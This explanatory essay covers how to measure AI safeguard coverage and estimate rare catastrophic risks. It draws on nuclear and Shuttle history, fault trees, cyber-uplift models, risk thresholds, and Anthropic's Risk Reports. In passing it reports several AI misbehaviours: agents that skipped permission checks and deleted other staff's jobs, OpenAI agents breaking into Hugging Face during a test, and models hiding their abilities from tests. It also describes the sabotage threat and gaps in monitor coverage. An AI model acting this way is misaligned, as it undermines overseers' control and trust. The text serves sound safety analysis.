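A safeguard's accuracy is the share of harmful requests it stops when it runs. Its coverage is the share of harmful requests on which it runs at all. The overall protection is the product of the two:

share of harmful requests stopped = coverage × accuracy

If a classifier checks 95% of harmful requests and stops 99% of those it checks, it misses about 6% of all harmful requests. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% would still leave about 5% missed. Checking every request at the original 99% accuracy would reduce the misses to 1%.

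Developers can easily overestimate coverage by measuring it over all requests. For a company that handles a billion requests a day, a gap of 133 million exchanges over eleven months equals about three hours of traffic and would barely change the overall percentage. But harmful requests may be concentrated in the gap, particularly if attackers learn of it. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 someone planning misuse could probably have been hired by one of the firms that employ its contractors. Developers therefore need to measure coverage separately for each route to the model, including test platforms and contractors' accounts.

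A developer can check each route by comparing the number of requests the model answered with the number the classifier examined, and by regularly sending requests that the classifier ought to block. A lack of flags on a route where harmful requests are common is another warning sign. Anthropic's contractors included people who were deliberately asking for dangerous help, so a working classifier would have flagged many of their conversations. An alert for any route with no flags for a week could have revealed the gap in May 2025.

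### Use inside the developer

Exposure begins before release, and some models are never released. Anthropic keeps one, which it calls Model 2, for internal use. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Anthropic's strongest released model at the time of the report. A developer can in principle measure exposure from internal use better than any other kind, because it controls the computers and knows every user, but its monitoring may cover only part of that use.

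Anthropic has AI monitors check records of its staff's AI use for harmful behaviour, and ai.rud.is lists the share that each monitor covers. One monitor checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. At 0.2%, a single harmful action has a 1 in 500 chance of being checked. It would have to happen about 350 times for there to be an even chance that at least one instance is checked.

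Accuracy reduces the chance further. A second stage filters out false alarms before anyone reads the results. thezvi notes that this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the real problems.

One incident happened entirely outside this monitoring because Anthropic did not log the AI use of the employee involved. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

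Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since extended their monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company now monitors most other internal use of frontier agents and is building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the training of its frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work.

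### Copies that nobody can recall

Exposure is hardest to measure for open models. A developer can count downloads from its own website, but one download may sit unused on a laptop while another serves a million people. The developer doesn't see the requests, and users can give the model any tools they like, remove its safeguards or retrain it. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone stop using the old one.

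Theft would have much the same effect on a closed model. Anthropic designed its current security to protect against criminal groups and corporate spies, and according to ai.rud.is, the most capable government attackers are explicitly outside its scope.

For an open model, the assessor should therefore assume that some users will run it without safeguards and with the best available tools, and should test it that way before publication. The bound of 3 in a million from the earlier tests would not apply, because it was measured with the safeguards on. A cautious developer can first offer the model only through its own servers and study how people use it, since it can publish the weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out.

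## Estimating the probability of rare and new harms

A developer can count the harmful answers that get past its safeguards, but it can't use counts to estimate the probability of a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet. Nuclear engineers had this problem in the early 1970s, when commercial reactors had not run long enough to show how often one would melt down. They did have records of how often pumps, valves and generators failed, and they used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate from those records the chance of an accident that no one had seen.

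### Fault trees and event trees

According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex machine.

An event tree starts with a mishap and follows what could happen next. It branches at each safety system according to whether that system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees to get the probabilities for the event tree's branches.

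Suppose an invented reactor springs a leak once in 100 years on average. Two pumps can replace the lost water, and either one is enough, but the water from both flows through a single valve. Each pump fails 1 time in 100 when needed, and the valve sticks shut 1 time in 1,000. Cooling fails if both pumps fail or the valve sticks:

both pumps fail = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

cooling fails = 1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0011

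The event tree then gives a meltdown probability of 0.01 × 0.0011 = 0.000011 a year, or about 1 in 90,000. If the building around the reactor fails to contain the radioactive material in one meltdown out of ten, the chance of a release is about 1 in 900,000 a year.

The valve causes about 90% of the cooling failures, so adding a third pump would hardly help. An engineer can learn this from the tree even if the failure rates are only roughly right.

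### How the estimates compared with the accidents

The *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so about one meltdown would be expected at the central estimate. There have been five, excluding small and experimental plants and some cases of partial melting: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about 1 per 4,000 reactor-years, which is five times the central estimate but below the study's upper bound.

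The comparison is rough, because the study examined two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. The meltdowns at Fukushima also had a single cause, a tsunami that flooded the emergency generators, and counting them as one accident reduces the total from five to three. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, there would be an 8% chance of three or more accidents by now, but only a 0.4% chance of five or more independent ones. The central estimate was probably too low, but not absurdly low.

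Fukushima also shows the main weakness of multiplying failure rates. Two pumps that each fail 1 time in 100 fail together 1 time in 10,000 only if no single event can disable both. In the invented reactor, a 1 in 500 chance that the cause of the leak also floods both pumps would nearly triple the chance that cooling fails, from 0.0011 to 0.0031.

Reviewers doubted the numbers before any of these accidents. In 1978 a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis told the commission that it could not determine whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and that the study had greatly understated its margin of error. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later began with a relief valve sticking open, a fairly minor fault, but the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.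 The study had found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the large pipe breaks that designers had concentrated on, so its account of how accidents happen was more reliable than its estimate of the total probability of an accident.

The Space Shuttle is a harsher test, though mostly of informal judgment. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, wrote in his appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. By 2011, NASA had flown 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, or about one loss per 68 missions. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million at the managers' 1 in 100,000 and 39% at the engineers'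 1 in 100.

A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, about 1 in 25, had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle, unlike these rockets, carried a crew, so its chance of success had to be close to 1. The base rate, meaning how often similar things had failed before, turned out to be a much better guide.

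### Replacing machine parts with attackers' steps

Frontier AI has no pumps with known failure rates, and nobody has a complete list of the ways it could fail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, keep the trees but apply them to the steps an attacker must take. Their method has six stages:

1. *Choose scenarios.* Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks this gives about 560 combinations, so they keep a small, plausible set in which AI is likely to matter.
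2. *Break each scenario into quantities.* These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from each successful attack.
3. *Estimate the baseline.* Past incidents and statistics show what the risk would be without AI.
4. *Choose indicators.* For each quantity, analysts pick a benchmark that measures a relevant ability.
5. *Estimate the uplift.* Experts judge how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
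6. *Combine the estimates.* A computer draws a value for every quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The results form a range instead of a single number. (Statisticians call this Monte Carlo simulation.)

The fifth stage uses expert elicitation, a structured way of getting estimates from specialists when data is scarce. Each expert first works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates privately, and the analysts combine the results. Procedures with repeated rounds and feedback like this are known as Delphi studies. An expert can need up to a month of part-time work to assess one scenario.

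### The added harm from one type of attack

Suppose criminals attack companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. To succeed, they must get into the network, take control of the main servers, and lock the data before anyone notices. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Without the AI model | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 300 |
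| Chance of getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of taking control of the servers | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of locking the data in time | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Successful attacks a year | 10 | 27 |
| Damage at $20 million each | $200 million | $540 million |

The number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by all three chances, so the baseline is 200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 10. The model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, is $340 million a year.

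No single probability rose by more than 0.1, yet the damage nearly tripled. There would be 15 successes if the model only increased the number of attempts, and 18 if it only made each attempt more effective. The two effects multiply, so a developer that examined them separately would find $100 million and $160 million of added harm and miss the other $80 million.

The uncertainties in these estimates multiply too. Suppose the experts think that, with the model, there could be 240 to 360 attempts, and that the three chances could be 0.5 to 0.7, 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.2 to 0.4. The lowest values would give 9.6 successes, slightly fewer than without the model, while the highest would give about 60 and more than $1 billion in added harm. The simulation usually gives a narrower range, because the four values are seldom all extreme at once. But an expert who is pessimistic about one quantity may be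 pessimistic about all of them, so Murray and colleagues draw all the values in each round from the same expert.

The $340 million estimate also depends on every attacker having unrestricted access to the model. If safeguards stopped 60% of attackers from using it and the rest gained as much as before, the added harm would fall to $136 million.

### When success at one step predicts success at the next

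Attackers differ in skill, as the novices in the biology trial did, so multiplying the three average chances can give the wrong total. Suppose half of the 200 baseline attempts come from skilled groups, with chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.45, and half come from unskilled ones, with chances of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, which would give 10 successful attacks a year. But the skilled groups succeed about 25 times a year, and the unskilled ones almost never do.

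The effect of the AI model then depends on who it helps. In each row below, the average chances with the model are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. In the last two rows, each group makes half of the 300 attempts.

| Assumption | Successes without the model | Successes with the model | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attackers are alike | 10 | 27 | $340 million |
| Skill varies, and the model improves only unskilled attackers' chances | 25.3 | 40.5 | $304 million |
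| Skill varies, and the model improves only skilled attackers' chances | 25.3 | 74.4 | $982 million |

An analyst who knew only the averages could not tell these cases apart. Dependence can also lower the total, for example if a break-in puts the defenders on alert.

The remedy is to ask experts how likely the second step is for an attacker who has already succeeded at the first. In the mixed group, this probability is 0.58, not 0.4, because most attackers who succeed at the first step are skilled. For the third step, the probability given success at the first two is about 0.44, not 0.25. Multiplying the number of attackers by 0.5, 0.58 and 0.44 gives the correct total of about 25 successes.

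A more general remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a set of probabilities and arrows show which variables influence others. Here an analyst would add a variable for the attacker's skill, with an arrow to each of the three steps. The analyst can also use the diagram to reason from effects back to causes. Before an attack, the chance that the attacker is skilled is 50%. It rises to 80% once the attacker has got into the computer network, and to 97% after they take control of the servers.

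*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such networks to track how close AI-assisted crime is to an intolerable level. The paper's example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The variables include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well attackers can personalise them, how much of the work AI can automate, and how many messages criminals send. Analysts would combine test results, crime statistics and expert opinion, and update the network with new evidence.

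In their example, Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which an automated system researched its targets and wrote to them. Its messages got 54% of recipients to click, about as many as human experts' messages did, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. They also cite a count of phishing attacks, which rose from 274,681 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. The experiment is better evidence about AI than the count is, because phishing could have grown for other reasons. But the experiment measured clicks, which are only the first step towards a loss. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats that their products address.

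Jackson and colleagues' proposal resembles the six-stage method of Murray and colleagues, which also uses Bayesian networks to combine estimates. The main difference is that Murray and colleagues start with a particular attack and calculate the damage, while Jackson and colleagues start with a description of intolerable risk and break it into measurable variables. Both approaches depend on including the right links in the network. Murray and colleagues' first models left out the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of attackers, although more people would probably try an attack that worked more often.

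Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a network by having experts check whether it covers the whole problem and matches known patterns of attack, and by comparing its output with red-team results. The hardest test is whether it would have predicted later incidents from the data available beforehand. They leave these tests to future research, so for now the argument for using networks on AI risk rests mainly on how well networks have worked in other fields with little data, such as shipping accidents and ecological damage.

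### What nine models of cyberattacks found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tested the six-stage method more fully in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They measured harm in dollars and tied their estimates to two benchmarks, one of hacking puzzles and one of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

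In seven of the nine models, the AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage, with the largest proportional rise in amateur phishing. Expected damage was even higher in a second calculation that assumed AI could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI has improved so much since October 2025 that the second calculation probably describes current systems better. Depending on the attack, the increase might come mainly from more attackers, a higher chance of success, or more damage from each success.

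Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part each had to give about 50 sets of estimates. For the other eight models, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they told to answer as five different cybersecurity experts.

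The ransomware model allows a comparison between the simulated and human experts. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success at each step were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities with no natural maximum, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' figure for the total increase in damage could be more than ten times as high. If the same gap exists in the other eight models, their results are far too low.

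Some results look like artefacts of the method. The expected damage from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies fell when attackers had AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. In the espionage model, small decreases in several factors combined into a large drop in the total. They also found that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. The drop in espionage damage is therefore little evidence that AI makes spies less effective.

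The human experts were not consistently reliable either. Someone who disagrees with most colleagues has a reason to give a wider range, but only some of the nine did. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

In one check, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can catch bad baseline figures, but the check involved only one reviewer, and catching a planted error is easier than knowing the true value. Agreement between human and simulated experts is also weak evidence, because both could be wrong.

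Nobody has yet compared the models' predictions with actual damage. The researchers hope to register predictions before uplift trials begin, and to look for changes in security companies' records. One of their models predicts many more ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all the tasks in the second benchmark, and they expect the rise to be large enough for those companies to notice. Even then, it would be hard to tell how much AI contributed, because attackers, defenders and AI models all change at once.

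The models also leave out safeguards on the AI and better defences, both of which would reduce the damage. The models may underestimate the largest losses, because experts gave ranges for average damage and not for extreme cases. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the models can already help compare risks and find the step where a new defence or a better test would be most useful, as the *Reactor Safety Study* did with small leaks.

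### When a mistake is more likely than the disaster

Estimates of very rare events have a further problem, which more data on attackers would not solve. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's reasoning is correct. To get the actual chance, a reader must also allow for a mistake:

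chance of catastrophe = (chance if the reasoning is right × chance that it is right) + (chance if the reasoning is wrong × chance that it is wrong)

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, and in that event the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The result is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering the report's own estimate further would make no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who, at a conference on catastrophic risks, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same 0.1% chance of a mistake, the answer would still be one in a million.

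A 0.1% chance of serious error is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. Ord and colleagues advise checking the underlying theory, the model built from it, and the calculations separately for errors. If the probabilities that these are sound are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the chance of at least one flaw is about 1.2%.

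Safety reports on particle colliders show that such errors occur even when the stakes are extremely high. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes a team of physicists who calculated that, under certain assumptions, the chance of destroying the Earth was below 1 in 5,000, and called this a comfortable margin. After a critic pointed out problems in the analysis, they revised the bound to 1 in 50,000 and no longer tried to say what level of risk was acceptable. The correction made the experiment look safer, but it showed that the first report's reasoning had been unsound.

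For ordinary risks, a mistake in the analysis might just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than estimated as that it is higher. But when the estimate is already one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be far higher. A harder problem is that the result depends on a second guess, the chance of catastrophe if the reasoning is wrong. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total is only about two in a billion. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a tiny estimate, but it doesn't provide a replacement.

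It suggests improving the estimate by finding a second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions. If each argument has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the other, both are wrong only once in a million cases. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is still one in a thousand, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. A second team using the same theory and data would help much less.

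AI risk models assume that tests measured the AI model's abilities accurately. Murray and colleagues note that if a model hid its abilities, or testers failed to bring them out, every estimate based on those tests would be too low. They expect this possibility to outweigh any other source of uncertainty, which would make checking the tests more important than refining the other numbers. In the ransomware example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests missed an important ability and that the added harm in that case is $2 billion. The expected added harm rises from $340 million to 0.9 × $340 million + 0.1 × $2 billion = $506 million.

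### Whether to give a number at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction should have no role in policy. They consider three ways to justify a forecast. The first is to use the record of similar past events, as insurers do, but human extinction caused by AI has no such record. The second is to calculate from well-tested laws, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path, but there is no comparable theory of AI and society. The third is personal judgment, and they see no evidence that anyone is good at judging events of this kind.

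In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The groups' forecasting records can't show which forecast is better either. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so a perfect score is 0. If there is no extinction, the experts score 0.0009 and the superforecasters about 0.00001. Both scores are close to perfect, although one forecast was about eight times the other.

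The usual reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still rely on one. Suppose releasing an AI model would bring $1 billion in benefits, and the only serious danger is a disaster costing $500 billion. A company that releases it to maximise expected benefit is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 1 in 500, even if nobody has written that down. If the figure is written down, critics can challenge it and the steps behind it. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is hard to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase and the damage stays the same, its builders know they have to revise it.

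This is a good argument for writing estimates down, but writing them down doesn't make them accurate. The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the Shuttle was also explicit. Readers may trust an official figure of 0.2% more than the guess behind it deserves. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, which makes the exact figure less important.

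Probability estimates are more reliable for some harms than for others. Ransomware attacks are recorded every year, so analysts can compare their forecasts with actual losses and correct them. Forecasts of human extinction cannot be checked this way, and estimating the probability of each step leading to it would only replace one guess with several. Biological attacks fall between the two. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of such attacks in recent years limits how common they can be. But by the same rule that applied to a million clean tests, 30 years without an attack would be consistent with a chance of up to about 10% a year. Those years would also provide little evidence about attackers who have help from new AI systems.

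## Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Some risk remains after a developer has added filters, access limits and monitors. Engineers call this the residual risk. Even with a good estimate of it, someone still has to decide how much is acceptable. It is better to decide this before seeing the estimate, because people who want to release a product can usually persuade themselves that its risk is tolerable.

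### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Many industries use a risk threshold, a level of risk beyond which a company must respond in a set way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. At that limit, an airliner that flew day and night for 30 years, or about 263,000 hours, would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of such a failure.

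British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to the safety gained.

Nobody can confirm the aviation limit by testing alone, because the rule for clean tests would require three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers have to calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts, and frontier AI has no such rates.

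Setting a limit also involves moral choices. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Whoever sets a limit for AI must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of precautions, and what to do when the estimates are poor. Koessler and her co-authors think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make these choices.

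### Limiting the risk or limiting the capability

A risk threshold for AI might limit how much a model may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold describes what a model must be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but they are only a proxy for harm. The computing power used in training is even easier to measure but is a worse proxy, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer study.

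At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define when severe risks would be intolerable. Companies have mostly done so with capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". The company will not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at the Critical level it must do the same during development. The capability levels do not specify how much risk is left once it has been "sufficiently minimized".

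Koessler and colleagues argue that stating that amount makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that a high estimate is fine. It also lets the company spend its safety budget consistently across dangers and avoids fixing particular safeguards too early. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a strict limit would reward people for producing low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds and use them to help choose capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to go ahead.

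An invented case shows how the two connect. A company decides that its model may add at most one successful attack of a certain kind per century, or 0.01 a year. It expects 100 groups to try each year, and almost none would succeed without the model. The success rate with the model must then stay below 1 in 10,000. If the attack has 20 independent steps, the highest acceptable reliability per step is

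p²⁰ = 0.0001, so p = 0.63

The capability threshold is therefore 63% per step. With a safeguard that reliably stops 99% of attempts, the company could accept 79%. Without the safeguard, if 1,000 groups try instead of 100, the threshold falls only to 56%, so even a large error in the estimated number of attackers changes it little. Errors in the test matter much more, because a model that scores 63% but actually achieves 70% would produce eight times the accepted number of attacks.

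A company has to respect whichever kind of threshold it chooses. thezvi expects Anthropic and other leading developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks such changes should be harder to justify, especially when a release is waiting. By August 2026, OpenAI's models were reaching the Critical level for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and began to rewrite its safety rules, which it admitted were out of date. Thresholds are meant to trigger pauses like this one. Rewriting the rules at the same time may have been necessary, but it made it harder for outsiders to judge whether the company had followed them.

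### What the EU and California require

Neither the European Union nor California has set a numerical limit. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each large-scale ("systemic") risk, a developer that signs the Code must define tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, justify where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and include a safety margin. It may proceed only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

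California's law SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to TensorFeed, its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It sets no minimum probability for that harm, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

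California can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to word them loosely. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to both sets of rules. The framework applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models only its staff use, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight.

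### Two ideas that resemble toxicology

The Code's safety margin has the same purpose as the uncertainty factors that toxicologists use. It must allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that understated its abilities, and safeguards that people get around. But the Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer, whereas a toxicologist's factor of ten is based on experience with many other chemicals.

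Risk is also harder to predict from a capability score than from a dose. In the 20-step example, a model that is exactly 63% reliable per step meets the limit. If a user later gives it a tool that detects each failure and lets it retry once, its reliability per step rises to 86% and it completes the attack about 5% of the time, more than 500 times the accepted rate. To allow for that single improvement, the company would have had to set its threshold at 39%, and a threshold only a few points below 63% would have added very little protection.

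Developers could base such margins on better evidence by recording how much older models' scores rose after release as people found better tools and prompts for them. These records would serve the same purpose as the toxicity data behind the factor of ten.

The Code also lets a developer do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that already meets certain conditions. The developer must not foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no known difference in its design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that would raise the risk. A model that qualifies does not need the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise asks for.

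Toxicologists use the same kind of inference, called read-across, to predict the toxicity of an untested chemical from tests on a similar one. This saves time and reduces animal testing, but it fails if the two chemicals differ in the property that causes harm. Methanol and ethanol are both simple alcohols, one carbon atom apart, but the body turns methanol into formic acid, so methanol can blind or kill at a dose where ethanol would cause only mild drunkenness.

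A chemist can explain that difference by how the body processes each molecule. For two AI models, the evidence of similarity is mostly benchmark scores, which may not cover the ability that matters. Read-across is a sensible way to approve a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but it offers little help with a model that outperforms all its predecessors, which is the case where regulators need help most.

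### Anthropic's four threats

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in publishing its judgment of the risk that remains. Its first attempt, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), put the risk of catastrophe from its models' own misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". The company now expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its models together with their safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rated four threats:

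- *Sabotage*: a model misuses its access inside an organisation, for instance by tampering with safety research. Very low but not negligible.
- *Automated research*: models speed up science, especially AI research, so much that they upset the balance of power or humans lose control. Very low.
- *Known chemical and biological weapons*: individuals or small groups build them with a model's help. Very low but not negligible.
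- *New chemical and biological weapons*: better-resourced groups create something far worse than COVID-19. Low, with substantial uncertainty.

The evidence on known weapons included a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. The second score is 2.5 times the first, just under Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for stronger safeguards. Given the margin of error, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, so the trial could not show whether the model had reached that threshold. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway.

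Anthropic has since required the same safeguards for every model at least as capable as Opus 4, without repeating the uplift trial. This is read-across in the cautious direction, because it assumes that the newer model is dangerous. But as a result, the February report had no uplift trial of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time. Anthropic conceded that it was hard to judge from good test results how much the model would help a real attacker over several months.

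By August, the ratings had risen. Anthropic now called the risk from misaligned models "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to thezvi. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company had grown less certain about autonomous systems and that AI had significantly sped up its research, though not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic also raised its rating for automated research from "very low" to "low", and revised its February rating for known weapons upwards after finding that its filters had not run on contractors' conversations. It still did not count cyberattacks among the main threats, which thezvi found odd.

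### What "very low" leaves undefined

A reader cannot tell from these labels how likely a catastrophe is, over what period, or how far apart "very low" and "low" are. Thezvi, who read all 186 pages of the August report, doubts that the labels are strictly defined. Koessler and colleagues mention "only proceed if risk is deemed low" as a possible threshold, but say that regulators in other industries very rarely use thresholds expressed in words.

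The August report gives some numbers for new biological weapons. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group makes an attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. For ten such groups, the product ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, the same range thezvi reports for the whole threat.

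The high end of that range is 400 times the low end. In February, Anthropic cited an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and it expects a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage. If the damage were $160 trillion, the expected loss would be $800 million a year at the low end and $320 billion at the high end. These figures cover the whole threat, and Anthropic's models may add only a small part of it. But a reader who sees only "low" cannot tell whether that part amounts to millions or billions of dollars a year.

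Thezvi also thinks the high end is too low, partly because laboratories have had accidental releases before. Critics can dispute an estimate of 5% to 20% much more easily than an adjective, which can stay the same while the risk grows. In another assessment, for example, Anthropic rated a risk as very low but higher than before.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic assesses the risk from its models in two ways. Marginal risk is the risk its models add to that from other developers' systems. Absolute risk, as Anthropic uses the term, is the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices.

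Marginal risk can be close to zero even when total risk is not. For example, four companies might offer models that are equally useful to criminals and that together lead to eight extra attacks a year. If any one company withdrew its model, the criminals would switch to the other three, and about as many attacks would happen. All four companies can therefore truthfully report that their marginal risk is close to zero.

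A company deciding on its own what to release has some reason to look at marginal risk, since holding back may only lose it customers. A regulator can change what all four companies do, so it needs to know the absolute risk. Publishing both figures, as Anthropic does, is therefore better than publishing only one. The difference between marginal and absolute risk also affects what companies are willing to promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) includes, as one of the complaints from Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, that the current version of Anthropic's policy abandons earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own.

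### An outside check on one rating

METR reviewed the February section on automated research, with access to some unpublished material. It concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the section did not adequately support a rating of "very low".

Anthropic's automated tests had largely stopped being useful. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set. On another it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out that the model equalled an entry-level researcher. The company therefore relied partly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reports that none of them thought so.

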